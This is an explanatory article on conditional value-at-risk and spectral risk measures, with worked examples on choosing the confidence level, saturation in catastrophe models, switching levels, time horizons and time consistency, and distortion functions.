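# Choosing the tail level in conditional value-at-risk and spectral risk measures

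## What do conditional value-at-risk and its confidence level measure?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a risk measure, a rule that turns the possible losses from a decision and their probabilities into a single number. That number is the average loss in the worst share of cases, and the user sets the size of the share by choosing a confidence level. At a level of 0.95, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases, and at 0.99 it is the average over the worst 1 per cent. A high level therefore limits the average to rare and severe outcomes, and lowering it brings in more ordinary ones.

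Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced conditional value-at-risk in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* as a tool for choosing investment portfolios, along with a minimisation formula that makes it easy to compute. The *Journal of Risk* published the paper in 2000. The idea is somewhat older, and they point to similar quantities in stochastic programming, the study of optimisation under uncertainty. The definition doesn't refer to money or markets, so it applies to any decision whose bad outcomes can be measured on a numerical scale.

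### A ten-case example

Conditional value-at-risk starts from a loss distribution, which gives the possible losses from a decision over a stated period and their probabilities. Larger numbers are worse. Suppose a company faces ten equally likely cases over the next year, with losses of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 million dollars. The expected loss is the average, 10 million dollars.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is risk managers' name for a quantile of the loss distribution, which is the loss at a given position in this ordering. At level α, VaR is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. In the example, VaR at level 0.8 is 8, because the loss is 8 or less in eight cases out of ten. CVaR at the same level is the average of the remaining two losses, 20 and 60, which is 40. The fraction of cases in the tail, 1−α, is called the tail share and is 0.2 here.

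VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure the losses beyond that point. If the worst case cost 6,000 instead of 60, VaR at 0.8 would still be 8, while CVaR would rise to 3,010. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, complain that practitioners often describe VaR as the most a portfolio can lose in its worst 5 per cent of cases, when it is the least. They also consider a firm that sells protection against a rare disaster, earning a little in most periods and occasionally losing an enormous sum. If the disaster has a probability below 5 per cent, the firm's VaR at 0.95 is negative, which indicates a gain. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note that keeping VaR at or below some amount is the same as keeping the probability of a larger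 loss at or below 1−α, so a VaR limit does not restrict how large those losses can be.

CVaR has a compact formula. Write VaR_u for VaR at level u. Then

CVaR_α = 1/(1−α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1.

CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from α upwards. With α at 0.8, VaR_u is 20 for levels between 0.8 and 0.9 and 60 for levels between 0.9 and 1, so the average is again 40. The formula also works for levels that fall partway through a case. At 0.85, the tail share is 15 per cent, which includes all of the worst case and half of the next one, so CVaR is (0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 20) / 0.15, or about 46.7.

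| Level α | Tail share 1−α | Cases in the tail share | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | all ten | – | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3, 5, 8, 20, 60 | 2 | 19.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20, 60 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | half of the case at 20, and 60 | 20 | 46.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | half of the case at 60 | 60 | 60 |

At level 0, shown in the first row, the tail share is the whole distribution and CVaR is the expected loss. CVaR never falls as the level rises. As the level approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss, or grows without limit if losses have no upper limit. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, CVaR reaches the worst loss before the level reaches 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that CVaR equals the largest loss whenever that loss has a probability greater than the tail share.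 The level thus connects the old rule of minimising the expected loss with the equally old rule of minimising the worst loss, however improbable it is.

### Why "mean loss beyond VaR" fails for catastrophes

A common, shorter description of CVaR is the mean loss beyond VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev defined it in roughly this way in their first paper, where they assumed that the loss distribution has no jumps and left the general case to a later paper. The shorter description is correct for distributions without jumps, but it fails when a loss exactly equal to VaR has positive probability. The simplest models of catastrophe have this form, since either the catastrophe happens or nothing is lost.

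Take a loss of 1,000 with probability 2 per cent, and no loss otherwise, at level 0.95. VaR is 0, because the chance of no loss is 98 per cent. "Beyond VaR" now has two possible readings, and both give a poor answer:

- If it means losses strictly greater than VaR, only the catastrophe qualifies, and the mean is 1,000. It would also be 1,000 if the catastrophe had a probability of one in a million.
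- If it means losses equal to VaR or greater, every case qualifies, and the mean is 20. That is the expected loss, so the level of 0.95 has had no effect.

Catastrophe accounts for two percentage points of the worst 5 per cent of cases and "no loss" for the other three, so CVaR, the average loss over those cases, is (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = 400. The integral formula gives the same figure, since VaR_u is 0 for levels from 0.95 to 0.98 and 1,000 above that.

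Rockafellar and Uryasev gave the general definition in 2002. When a lump of probability, or atom, sits at VaR, the calculation includes only the piece needed to fill the tail share, which they call splitting the atom. Equivalently, CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the mean loss strictly beyond it. The weight on VaR is the probability of a loss no greater than VaR, minus α, divided by 1−α. In the catastrophe example this weight is (0.98 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.6, and CVaR is again 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. In 2008 Sarykalin and colleagues warned against the still-popular belief that CVaR is the average of the outcomes above VaR. They give an example with six equally likely scenarios and a level of 7/12, for which the tail consists of the two worst scenarios and half of the third-worst.

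Splitting also keeps CVaR from jumping when the level changes slightly. In the catastrophe example, moving the level from 0.979 to 0.981 raises the mean loss at or above VaR from 20 to 1,000, but CVaR only from about 952 to 1,000.

In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) formalized "average loss in the worst 100α% cases", where α is the tail share, as expected shortfall and proved that it is identical to CVaR. They also proved that, as the number of independent samples grows, the average of the worst 5 per cent converges to CVaR at 0.95, even when individual loss values have positive probability. The sample estimate of VaR need not converge when the quantile is not unique.

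### Names and notation

Expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and tail value-at-risk usually name the same quantity as CVaR. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) traces several of these names to the papers that use them and notes that all of them rest on the expectation of the tail. Some older papers, however, use the names for the defective versions. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that "tail VaR" has meant the mean loss at or above VaR, "mean shortfall" the mean loss strictly above it, and "mean excess loss" the mean shortfall minus VaR. Acerbi and colleagues use the abbreviation CVaR for credit value-at-risk, which is unrelated. Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" because, when a single loss value has positive probability, there may be no event defined by the size of the loss whose conditional mean is CVaR.

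The symbol α causes more confusion than the names because papers use it for different quantities. Acerbi and Tasche use α for the tail share, so their expected shortfall at level 0.05 is CVaR at a confidence level of 0.95. They also count losses as negative numbers. In their first paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev use β for the confidence level and α for an amount of loss. Sarykalin and colleagues define α as the confidence level but mistakenly quote a formula for expected shortfall whose integral runs from 0 to α. Under their definitions, that formula averages the mildest losses instead of the worst. A "level" of 1 or 5 per cent nearly always means the tail share.

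### Coherence holds at every level

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk, and called measures that meet them coherent. A position that never loses more than another must not count as riskier, adding a certain loss must raise the risk by the amount of that loss, doubling a position must double its risk, and the risk of two positions together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR meets all four conditions at every confidence level.

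VaR breaks the last condition, and so does the mean loss at or above VaR. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 3 per cent and the confidence level is 0.95. VaR is 0 for either bond alone and 100 for the pair, so diversification appears to increase risk. The mean loss at or above VaR is 3 for either bond and 100 for the pair. CVaR is 60 for either bond and 100 for the pair, which is below the sum of 120.

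Coherence is a good reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but it doesn't help choose the level. Sarykalin and colleagues note that expected loss and maximum loss, the two ends of the scale, are also coherent. Someone who requires only coherence can still choose any level, or blend several levels into a spectral measure.

### The level is a judgement about which cases count

The confidence level in CVaR is a choice about how to measure risk, whereas a 95 per cent confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an estimate. The procedure behind such an interval would capture the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples, and more data generally make the interval narrower. The company in the ten-case example knows its loss distribution exactly, so it has nothing to estimate. It must still decide whether to measure its risk as 10, 19.2, 40 or 60, each of which is correct for its own level.

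Suppose an insurer offers to take over the company's losses for a fixed price of 15. At level 0 the company should decline, because its expected loss is only 10. At level 0.5 it should accept, because its CVaR is 19.2. Two directors who agree on every loss and probability could still disagree about the insurance. Better forecasts would not resolve this, because they disagree about whether the five milder cases should count in the decision at all. That is a question about values, so the choice of level is normative.

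Acerbi and colleagues distinguish the confidence level from statistical error. They describe the level as selecting the "worst cases" to consider, and the analyst chooses it together with the time horizon (5 per cent and seven days in their illustration). Statistical error arises later, when the analyst estimates the resulting number, and it can be very large. They warn that a reported VaR of 100 euros may have a true margin of error of plus or minus 10,000 euros.

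Estimation has some bearing on the choice of level, because a tail that begins further out contains fewer observations. Acerbi and colleagues note that the error in VaR is particularly large when the tail share is very small. Sarykalin and colleagues add that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. An analyst may reasonably settle for a lower level because of these limits on estimation, but scarce data do not make a catastrophe less probable or less severe.

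Using a customary level also involves a judgement. Rockafellar and Uryasev described 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as commonly used values and ran their portfolio example at all three. An investor who adopts 0.95 because it is customary is still deciding to ignore differences among the mildest 95 per cent of outcomes, and to give a loss that barely enters the tail the same weight, per unit of probability, as ruin.

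## How much does the answer change when the level changes?

Raising the level from 0.95 to 0.99 can leave CVaR unchanged or, if losses are never negative, multiply it by up to five. In the ten-case example, CVaR stays the same because the worst case alone makes up the whole tail at both levels. The change is largest when the worst outcome is rare and far worse than all the others, as catastrophes usually are.

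### Three outcomes at six levels

Suppose a decision has a 90 per cent chance of no loss, a 9 per cent chance of a loss of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000.

At level 0.95 the tail share is 5 per cent. The loss of 1,000 takes up one percentage point of it and contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The loss of 10 takes up the other four points and contributes 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. CVaR is therefore (10 + 0.4) / 0.05 = 208.

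| Level α | Tail share | What fills the tail share | Calculation | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% at 1,000, 9% at 10, 90% at 0 | (10 + 0.9 + 0) / 1 | 10.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1% at 1,000, 9% at 10 | (10 + 0.9) / 0.10 | 109 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1% at 1,000, 4% at 10 | (10 + 0.4) / 0.05 | 208 |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 1% at 1,000, 1.5% at 10 | (10 + 0.15) / 0.025 | 406 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% at 1,000 | 10 / 0.01 | 1,000 |
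| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1% at 1,000 | 1 / 0.001 | 1,000 |

Between levels 0 and 0.90, raising the level only removes cases with no loss, so the sum in brackets stays at 10.9 and the loss of 1,000 accounts for 92 per cent of CVaR. Above 0.90 the loss of 10 begins to drop out, but at 0.95 the larger loss still accounts for only 96 per cent. In this example, then, raising the level mainly makes both losses count for more relative to a sure cost, and does little to change how they compare with each other.

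Close levels can give very different answers. Raising the level from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 11 to CVaR, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 495. The tail share is a better guide than the level, since CVaR nearly doubles here each time the tail share halves, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR never jumps as the level changes, but this is little help in choosing between 0.95 and 0.99, because CVaR differs greatly between those levels.

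Both ends of the scale have well-known faults. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, argues that expected values suit long-run operations in which good and bad results can average out, and asks who would accept a building that is safe only on average. He objects to worst-case analysis because it considers only the worst outcomes, even highly unlikely ones, and may leave no acceptable option, as when no available design can withstand every conceivable earthquake. In the three-outcome example, CVaR is already a worst-case rule at 0.99, a level many people would not consider extreme. *Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits* reports portfolio calculations in which lowering the level improved overall performance.

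### The two-outcome formula

The arithmetic becomes simpler if a catastrophe either happens, with probability p and loss L, or does not happen, with no loss. VaR_u is then 0 for levels u up to 1−p and L for higher levels. CVaR averages VaR_u over the levels from α to 1, a stretch of length 1−α. The part of this stretch on which VaR_u equals L has length p or 1−α, whichever is smaller. Multiplying that length by L and dividing by 1−α gives

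CVaR_α = L × min(1, p/(1−α)).

In *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, Pflug and Pichler (2015) use the same formula in a proof about decisions made over time.

When p is below the tail share, CVaR is the expected loss pL multiplied by 1/(1−α), the probability multiplier. The multiplier is 10 at level 0.90, 20 at 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At 0.95, a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe has the same weight as a 40 per cent chance would have in an expected-loss calculation. The multiplier is the same however small p is, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe at level 0.95 still adds only 0.00002L.

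Once p reaches the tail share, the catastrophe fills the tail and CVaR equals L. Above this saturation point, CVaR no longer depends on p. At level 0.95, cutting p from 10 to 6 per cent leaves CVaR at L. Cutting p from 4 to 2 per cent, a reduction half as large, lowers CVaR from 0.8 L to 0.4 L.

| Level α | Fall in CVaR when p goes from 10% to 6% | Fall in CVaR when p goes from 4% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
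| 0 | 0.04 L | 0.02 L |
| 0.90 | 0.4 L | 0.2 L |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.4 L |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0.5 L |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.33 L |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the level can therefore lower the value placed on prevention. The value of cutting p from 4 to 2 per cent rises with the level up to 0.96, where a 4 per cent catastrophe just fills the tail share, then falls to zero at 0.98 and stays there. Someone who raises the level out of caution may place no value on halving the probability of disaster. To keep CVaR responsive to a danger of probability p, the level has to stay below 1−p, so a more probable catastrophe requires a lower level.

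### Whether saturation is a defect

CVaR at level 0.95 is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, so it equals L whether the catastrophe has a probability of 10 or 6 per cent. This saturation is harmless for anyone who cares only about those cases, because they have no reason to value a reduction from 10 to 6 per cent. It is also harmless if an organisation uses CVaR as a limit. A rule that CVaR at 0.95 must not exceed 0.8 L rejects every plan with a catastrophe probability above 4 per cent, and it does not matter that the rejected plans all have similar scores.

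Using CVaR to decide how much to spend on prevention can cause trouble. Suppose that cutting p from 10 to 6 per cent costs c whether or not the catastrophe happens. CVaR at 0.95 then rises from L to L + c, so someone who minimises it would refuse to pay anything for the reduction. The same person would pay up to 0.4 L to cut p from 4 to 2 per cent, even though the first reduction lowers expected loss by twice as much. It is hard to think of a reason why protection should be worthless against a 10 per cent danger but extremely valuable against a 4 per cent danger, and people who adopt 0.95 because it is customary have probably not considered one.

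The same problem affects prevention in stages. A programme that cuts p from 10 to 2 per cent lowers CVaR by 0.6 L, but its first stage, from 10 to 6 per cent, does not lower it. A planner who assesses each stage separately by its effect on CVaR would therefore reject the first stage and never start the programme.

Researchers have met this difficulty in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Greenberg and colleagues, examines a standard method that adjusts the program's behaviour to improve the average of its worst results. In one maze, as many as 90 per cent of runs reached neither the target nor the guard, and all of these received the same low score. If identical worst scores fill more than the tail share, the method gives no direction for improvement and learning stops, even if a few runs have succeeded.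 Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that the chance of escaping it falls exponentially as the block of identical scores grows beyond the tail share.

A search for the plan with the best CVaR can fail to reach a plan that CVaR itself would rank higher. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) traces this problem to the flat lower end of the distribution of results. It describes a recommended remedy, which is to start with a tail share near 1, close to using the expected result, and gradually shrink it to its target. The experiments show that saturation can block the search, but they don't show that CVaR values outcomes wrongly, because they only concern a search method.

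Another possible remedy is to break ties in CVaR by expected value. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) proposes a method that keeps CVaR at its best attainable value and then optimises the expected value. This would favour a 6 per cent danger over a 10 per cent one if the reduction were free, but it would not justify paying the sure cost c, because paying raises CVaR and the options are then no longer tied.

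Saturation also depends on how the analyst describes the catastrophe. The two-outcome model gives every catastrophe the same loss. Suppose instead that half of catastrophes cost 500 and half cost 1,000. At level 0.95, a total catastrophe probability of 10 per cent gives a CVaR of 1,000, because the worse kind fills the 5 per cent tail. At 6 per cent, the worse kind fills only three of the tail's five percentage points, and CVaR is (0.03 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 500) / 0.05 = 800. The same reduction in probability that left CVaR unchanged in the two-outcome model now lowers it by 200. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists the flat tail among the limitations of CVaR methods, and notes that researchers who assume continuous rewards often overlook it. A more detailed model is an improvement where severity varies. But some losses have a ceiling, and a firm whose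 owners can lose no more than their capital may face the same maximum loss in many different disasters.

### The switching level

Changing the level can change CVaR a great deal without changing the decision. Suppose the choice is between a sure loss of 5 and a 2 per cent chance of losing 100. The sure loss has a CVaR of 5 at every level. The gamble has a CVaR of 2/(1−α) up to a level of 0.98, and 100 from there on. The two are equal at 0.6, which is the switching level. Below it the gamble has the lower CVaR, and above it the sure loss does. Two directors who favour levels of 0.8 and 0.99 would put the gamble's CVaR at 10 and 100 respectively, but both would choose the sure loss.

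For a sure cost c against a two-outcome catastrophe, setting pL/(1−α) equal to c gives

α = 1 − pL/c.

The formula applies when c lies between the expected loss pL and L. Below that range, paying is better at every level, and above it, paying is never better. The decision-maker should pay if the probability multiplier is greater than c/(pL), which is the price of complete protection as a multiple of the expected loss.

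| Sure cost c, against a 2% chance of losing 100 | Cost as a multiple of expected loss | Switching level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.98 |

Someone who adopts a level of 0.95 is therefore willing to pay up to 20 times the expected loss for complete protection, as long as the price does not exceed the loss itself. Few people who use the level would describe it this way, but this commitment is easier to judge than the number 0.95. The same method works for more complicated distributions. In the earlier insurance example, where the company could pay 15 to remove all its losses, the switching level is about 0.34.

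Uncertainty about the probability of the catastrophe also makes the switching level uncertain. With a sure cost of 5 and a loss of 100, the switching level is 0.8 if the probability is 1 per cent and 0.2 if it is 4 per cent. People who disagree about whether to pay the sure cost may therefore disagree about the probability, even when they seem to disagree about attitudes to risk.

Some pairs of options have more than one switching level. Pflug and Pichler give an example with two plans, each with four equally likely losses. Plan A loses 59, 59, 11 or 7, and plan B loses 60, 52, 28 or 0. Plan A has the lower expected loss (34 against 35) and the lower worst loss (59 against 60), but at level 0.5 plan B has the lower CVaR (56 against 59). Plan B has the lower CVaR between levels of about 0.41 and 0.71, and plan A has the lower CVaR outside that range. An option that is better at both ends of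 the scale can therefore be worse in the middle, so the decision-maker can ignore the choice of level altogether only if one option has the lower CVaR at every level.

### The multiplier as an allowance for error

The probability multiplier can also be interpreted as a limit on errors in the probabilities. CVaR at level α is the highest expected loss under any distribution that raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/(1−α). Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use this fact to interpret CVaR as protection against model errors, with the multiplier setting how large those errors can be. In the three-outcome example at level 0.95, the worst permitted distribution raises the probability of losing 1,000 from 1 to 20 per cent and puts the other 80 per cent on the loss of 10. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10 = 208, the same as before.

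Someone who thinks the estimated probability of a catastrophe could be too low by a factor of at most 20 could cite this to support a level of 0.95, but would need evidence for the belief. A level of 0.95 also doesn't account for outcomes the model omits, because their probability stays at zero when multiplied by 20.

### A level means nothing without a period

Each probability in these examples applies to a particular period of time. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only once and, until it does, has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Over a single year, CVaR at 0.95 is 0.01/0.05 × L, or 0.2 L. Over 20 years, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent, which exceeds the 5 per cent tail share, so CVaR is L.

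| Period | Probability of catastrophe | CVaR at level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 0.20 L |
| 2 years | 2.0% | 0.40 L |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0.98 L |
| 6 years | 5.9% | L |
| 20 years | 18.2% | L |

Adding up the annual figures does not solve the problem, because twenty years at 0.2 L would come to 4 L, four times the largest possible loss. The meaning of a level also changes with the period. To get a CVaR of 0.2 L over 20 years, the decision-maker would have to lower the level to about 0.09, which is very close to using expected loss.

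The period can also determine whether prevention reduces CVaR. At the 0.95 level, halving the annual risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent halves the one-year CVaR, from 0.2 L to 0.1 L. Over 20 years, the halved risk is still 9.5 per cent, so CVaR stays at L. The annual risk would have to fall below about 0.26 per cent to bring the 20-year CVaR below L. Two analysts who agree on the risk, the preventive measure and the level could therefore make opposite recommendations because they use different periods.

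CVaR also depends on whether the risks in different years are independent. An engineer might think there is a 2 per cent chance that a dam has a hidden fault, and that a faulty dam has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year. The probability of failure in the first year is again 1 per cent. Over 20 years it rises only to about 2 per cent, because a sound dam stays sound, and CVaR at 0.95 is 0.4 L instead of L. To calculate CVaR for a longer period, the analyst therefore needs to know how the risks of different years are related, as well as the one-year probability.

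Financial firms usually state the period together with the level. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) gives the typical case of VaR over ten days with a tail share of 1 per cent, and notes that the calculation assumes the portfolio stays fixed throughout. That simplification may be tolerable for ten days, but over 20 years people will learn new things and change their plans, and the level may have to change in response.

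### Why the level may have to change as events unfold

A decision rule is time-inconsistent if it favours one plan now but will favour another later, whatever happens in between. CVaR at a fixed level can be time-inconsistent, as Pflug and Pichler show with two plans, A and B, at level 1/3. Before learning the outcome, the decision-maker will receive either bad or good news, each with probability one half. The news narrows each plan to two equally likely losses.

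| | Losses after bad news | Losses after good news | CVaR before the news | CVaR after bad news | CVaR after good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 59 or 11 | 59 or 7 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| Plan B | 52 or 28 | 60 or 0 | 49 | 46 | 45 |

Plan A is better before the news, but plan B is better after either kind of news. A decision-maker who applies the same level throughout would therefore choose plan A today, knowing they will prefer plan B tomorrow. This happens because a fixed level covers a different set of worst cases each time it is applied. Before the news, the worst two-thirds of plan B's cases exclude the case with no loss. After good news, only two cases remain, and the worst two-thirds of them must include part of the no-loss case, which lowers plan B's CVaR.

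Pflug and Pichler restore consistency by adjusting the level. The new tail share is the fraction of the remaining cases that were in the original tail. For plan A this fraction is 5/6 after bad news and 1/2 after good news, so the level, which is one minus the tail share, moves from 1/3 to 1/6 or 1/2 respectively. At these levels plan A is again better in both situations, with 39.8 against 42.4 after bad news and 59 against 60 after good news. *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) likewise concludes that the risk profile has to vary over time.

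With this adjustment, the consistent level is 0 when news is so bad that every remaining case belonged to the original worst 5 per cent, so the decision-maker should minimise expected loss from then on. The level is 1, which is the worst-case rule, when news is so good that none of the remaining cases belonged to that tail. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* treats this caution as unnecessary and shows how to pursue the best expected value after such good news without making the overall CVaR worse.

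Pflug and Pichler use counterexamples to argue that only expected loss and the worst case remain consistent without any such adjustment. Even a fixed blend of the two fails. Nesting, which means calculating CVaR at the last stage and then taking the CVaR of the results at each earlier stage, gives consistency but can be extremely cautious. Suppose a catastrophe requires two successive failures, each with a probability of 5 per cent. Its overall probability is 0.25 per cent, and ordinary CVaR at 0.95 is 0.05 L. Nested CVaR at 0.95 is the full L, because the multiplier of 20 applies at each stage. Chow and colleagues also criticise nested measures for allowing the worst to happen at every step.

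The adjusted levels depend on the plans being compared, and Pflug and Pichler acknowledge that they cannot be laid down as a rule in advance. Chow and colleagues built a planning method on the changing level, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that it can select a bad plan. In the paper's counterexample, which measures gains instead of losses, the method predicts a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the error to a gap between the value the method assigns to a plan and the plan's actual CVaR.

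A decision-maker can instead fix the whole plan at the start, including the response to each piece of news, and keep to it. This preserves the original CVaR, but the plan may later require an action that the decision-maker would reject if they applied CVaR again at the original level.

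## How do spectral and distortion risk measures weight the whole tail?

CVaR gives equal weight to every case in the tail and none to the rest. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures*, object that someone who uses CVaR is risk-neutral between better and worse outcomes inside the tail. A spectral risk measure can replace the step in weight at the edge of the tail with a curve that rises gradually from the mildest case to the worst.

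### A weight for every quantile

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, defined spectral measures, and the *Journal of Banking & Finance* published the work as *Spectral measures of risk* (2002). With losses counted as positive numbers, the definition is

M = ∫ φ(u) × VaR_u du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The function φ(u) is the weight, per unit of probability, on the loss at position u in the ranking from mildest (0) to worst (1). It must never be negative, never fall as u rises, and integrate to 1 from u = 0 to u = 1. For expected loss, φ is 1 everywhere. For CVaR, φ is 0 below the level α and 1/(1−α) above it.

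The function φ(u) = 2u rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. In the ten-case example, it gives the mildest case 1 per cent of the weight, the next 3 per cent, and so on up to 17 per cent for the loss of 20 and 19 per cent for the loss of 60. All ten cases affect the weighted average, which is 17.28 million dollars, compared with an expected loss of 10 and a CVaR at 0.8 of 40. Acerbi recommends a φ that is positive everywhere to investors who want to distinguish between portfolios that differ only in their milder outcomes, because CVaR at a high level would rate those portfolios as equal.

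Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if φ meets the three conditions. He summarized the result as "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". The measure is easy to calculate. An analyst with a thousand simulated losses sorts them from smallest to largest, multiplies each by its weight, and sums the results. The weights must never decrease as the losses grow, and they must add up to one.

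### From weights to distorted probabilities

For catastrophes it helps to add up φ from the worst end. The total weight on the worst share p of cases is

g(p) = ∫ φ(u) du, with u running from 1−p to 1.

This is the distortion function. It starts at 0, ends at 1 and turns the probability of exceeding a loss into a decision weight. In a two-outcome catastrophe, VaR_u equals L on exactly the stretch from 1−p to 1 and is 0 elsewhere, so the spectral measure is

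M = L × g(p).

If g(0.01) is 0.2, a catastrophe with a 1 per cent probability counts as much as one with a 20 per cent probability would in an expected-loss calculation. For CVaR, g(p) is min(1, p/(1−α)), which reproduces its two-outcome formula.

With more than two outcomes, the weight on each loss is the increase in g across its slice of probability, starting from the worst loss. The earlier three-outcome decision, with a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of losing 10, has the value 1,000 × g(0.01) + 10 × [g(0.10) − g(0.01)]. For CVaR at 0.95, this is 200 + 8 = 208, as before.

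Any function g that rises from 0 to 1 defines a distortion risk measure. The measure is coherent only if g is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. The slope of g at p is φ(1−p), so g is concave exactly when φ never decreases towards the worst cases.

An example with two factories shows why coherence requires this. Suppose each factory loses 1 if a shared hazard occurs, which has probability q, and also loses 1 if its own separate hazard occurs, which has probability e. No two of the three hazards can occur together. Each factory alone loses 1 with probability q+e, so its risk is g(q+e). The pair loses 2 with probability q and 1 with probability 2e, so its risk is g(q) + g(q+2e). For the combined risk not to exceed the sum of the separate risks, g(q) + g(q+2e) must be at most 2g(q+e). This means that g at the midpoint of q and q+2e must be at least the average of its values at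 those two points. If this holds for every q and e, g is concave. Acerbi's proof uses a similar construction.

VaR is a distortion measure that fails this test. At level 0.95 its g is 0 up to a probability of 5 per cent and then jumps to 1. Each of the two risky bonds alone falls below that jump, with g(0.03) = 0, and the pair falls above it, with g(0.06) = 1.

### Where the idea came from

Weighting outcomes by rank predates coherent risk measures. In the 1980s, the economists John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed theories of choice in which people transform the probabilities of ranked outcomes. Quiggin's theory also transforms the outcomes through a utility function, as expected utility theory does. Yaari's "dual theory", published in 1987, leaves the outcomes unchanged and represents attitudes to risk entirely through the transformed probabilities. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion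 of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) describes spectral measures as numerical representations of preferences that satisfy Yaari's axioms, with risk aversion corresponding to weights that rise towards the worst losses. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility also applies a function to the probabilities of ranked outcomes.

Actuaries arrived at the same mathematics by pricing insurance. Acerbi acknowledges that a theorem Shaun Wang published in an actuarial journal in 1996 is remarkably similar to his own, and that Wang wrote it before anyone had proposed the axioms of coherence.

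### Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs

Every spectral measure is an average of CVaRs at different levels. Acerbi found this by asking which other coherent measures he could build from such averages. CVaR at level α contributes a step to φ that starts at α and has height 1/(1−α), and adding many small steps can produce any rising curve. Given φ, the weight on CVaRs near level α is (1−α) times the rise in φ there, and the weight on expected loss is φ(0).

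For φ(u) = 2u, the weights on CVaR at each level α follow the density 2(1−α), so low levels get the most weight and the average level is one third. A cruder mixture puts half the weight on expected loss and half on CVaR at 0.95. Its φ is 0.5 up to position 0.95 and 10.5 beyond it, so a catastrophe with a 1 per cent probability gets 10.5 per cent of the weight.

Shigeo Kusuoka published a more general theorem in 2001. As van Beesten states it, any coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution equals the highest value among some set of CVaR mixtures. For spectral measures, the set contains a single mixture. Spectral measures are the coherent measures of this kind for which the risks of two losses add up whenever the losses always rise and fall together, and so can never hedge each other.

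A committee that cannot agree on whether to use a level of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 could therefore take a weighted average of CVaR at all three and still have a coherent measure, though it would have to agree on the weights.

### Five families of distortion function

Analysts usually pick g from a one-parameter family. In the table, N is the standard normal distribution function, so N(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

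| Family | g(p) | Parameter | Graph of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | min(1, p/(1−α)) | level α | straight line from the origin, then flat at 1 |
| Dual power | 1 − (1−p)^k | number of draws k, at least 1 | steep at first, bending smoothly towards 1 |
| Exponential | (1−e^(−kp)) / (1−e^(−k)) | rate k, above 0 | almost the same as dual power when k is large |
| Proportional hazard | p^(1/r) | aversion r, at least 1 | vertical at the origin, then a long gradual rise |
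| Wang transform | N(N⁻¹(p) + λ) | shift λ, at least 0 | vertical at the origin, flattening as it nears 1 |

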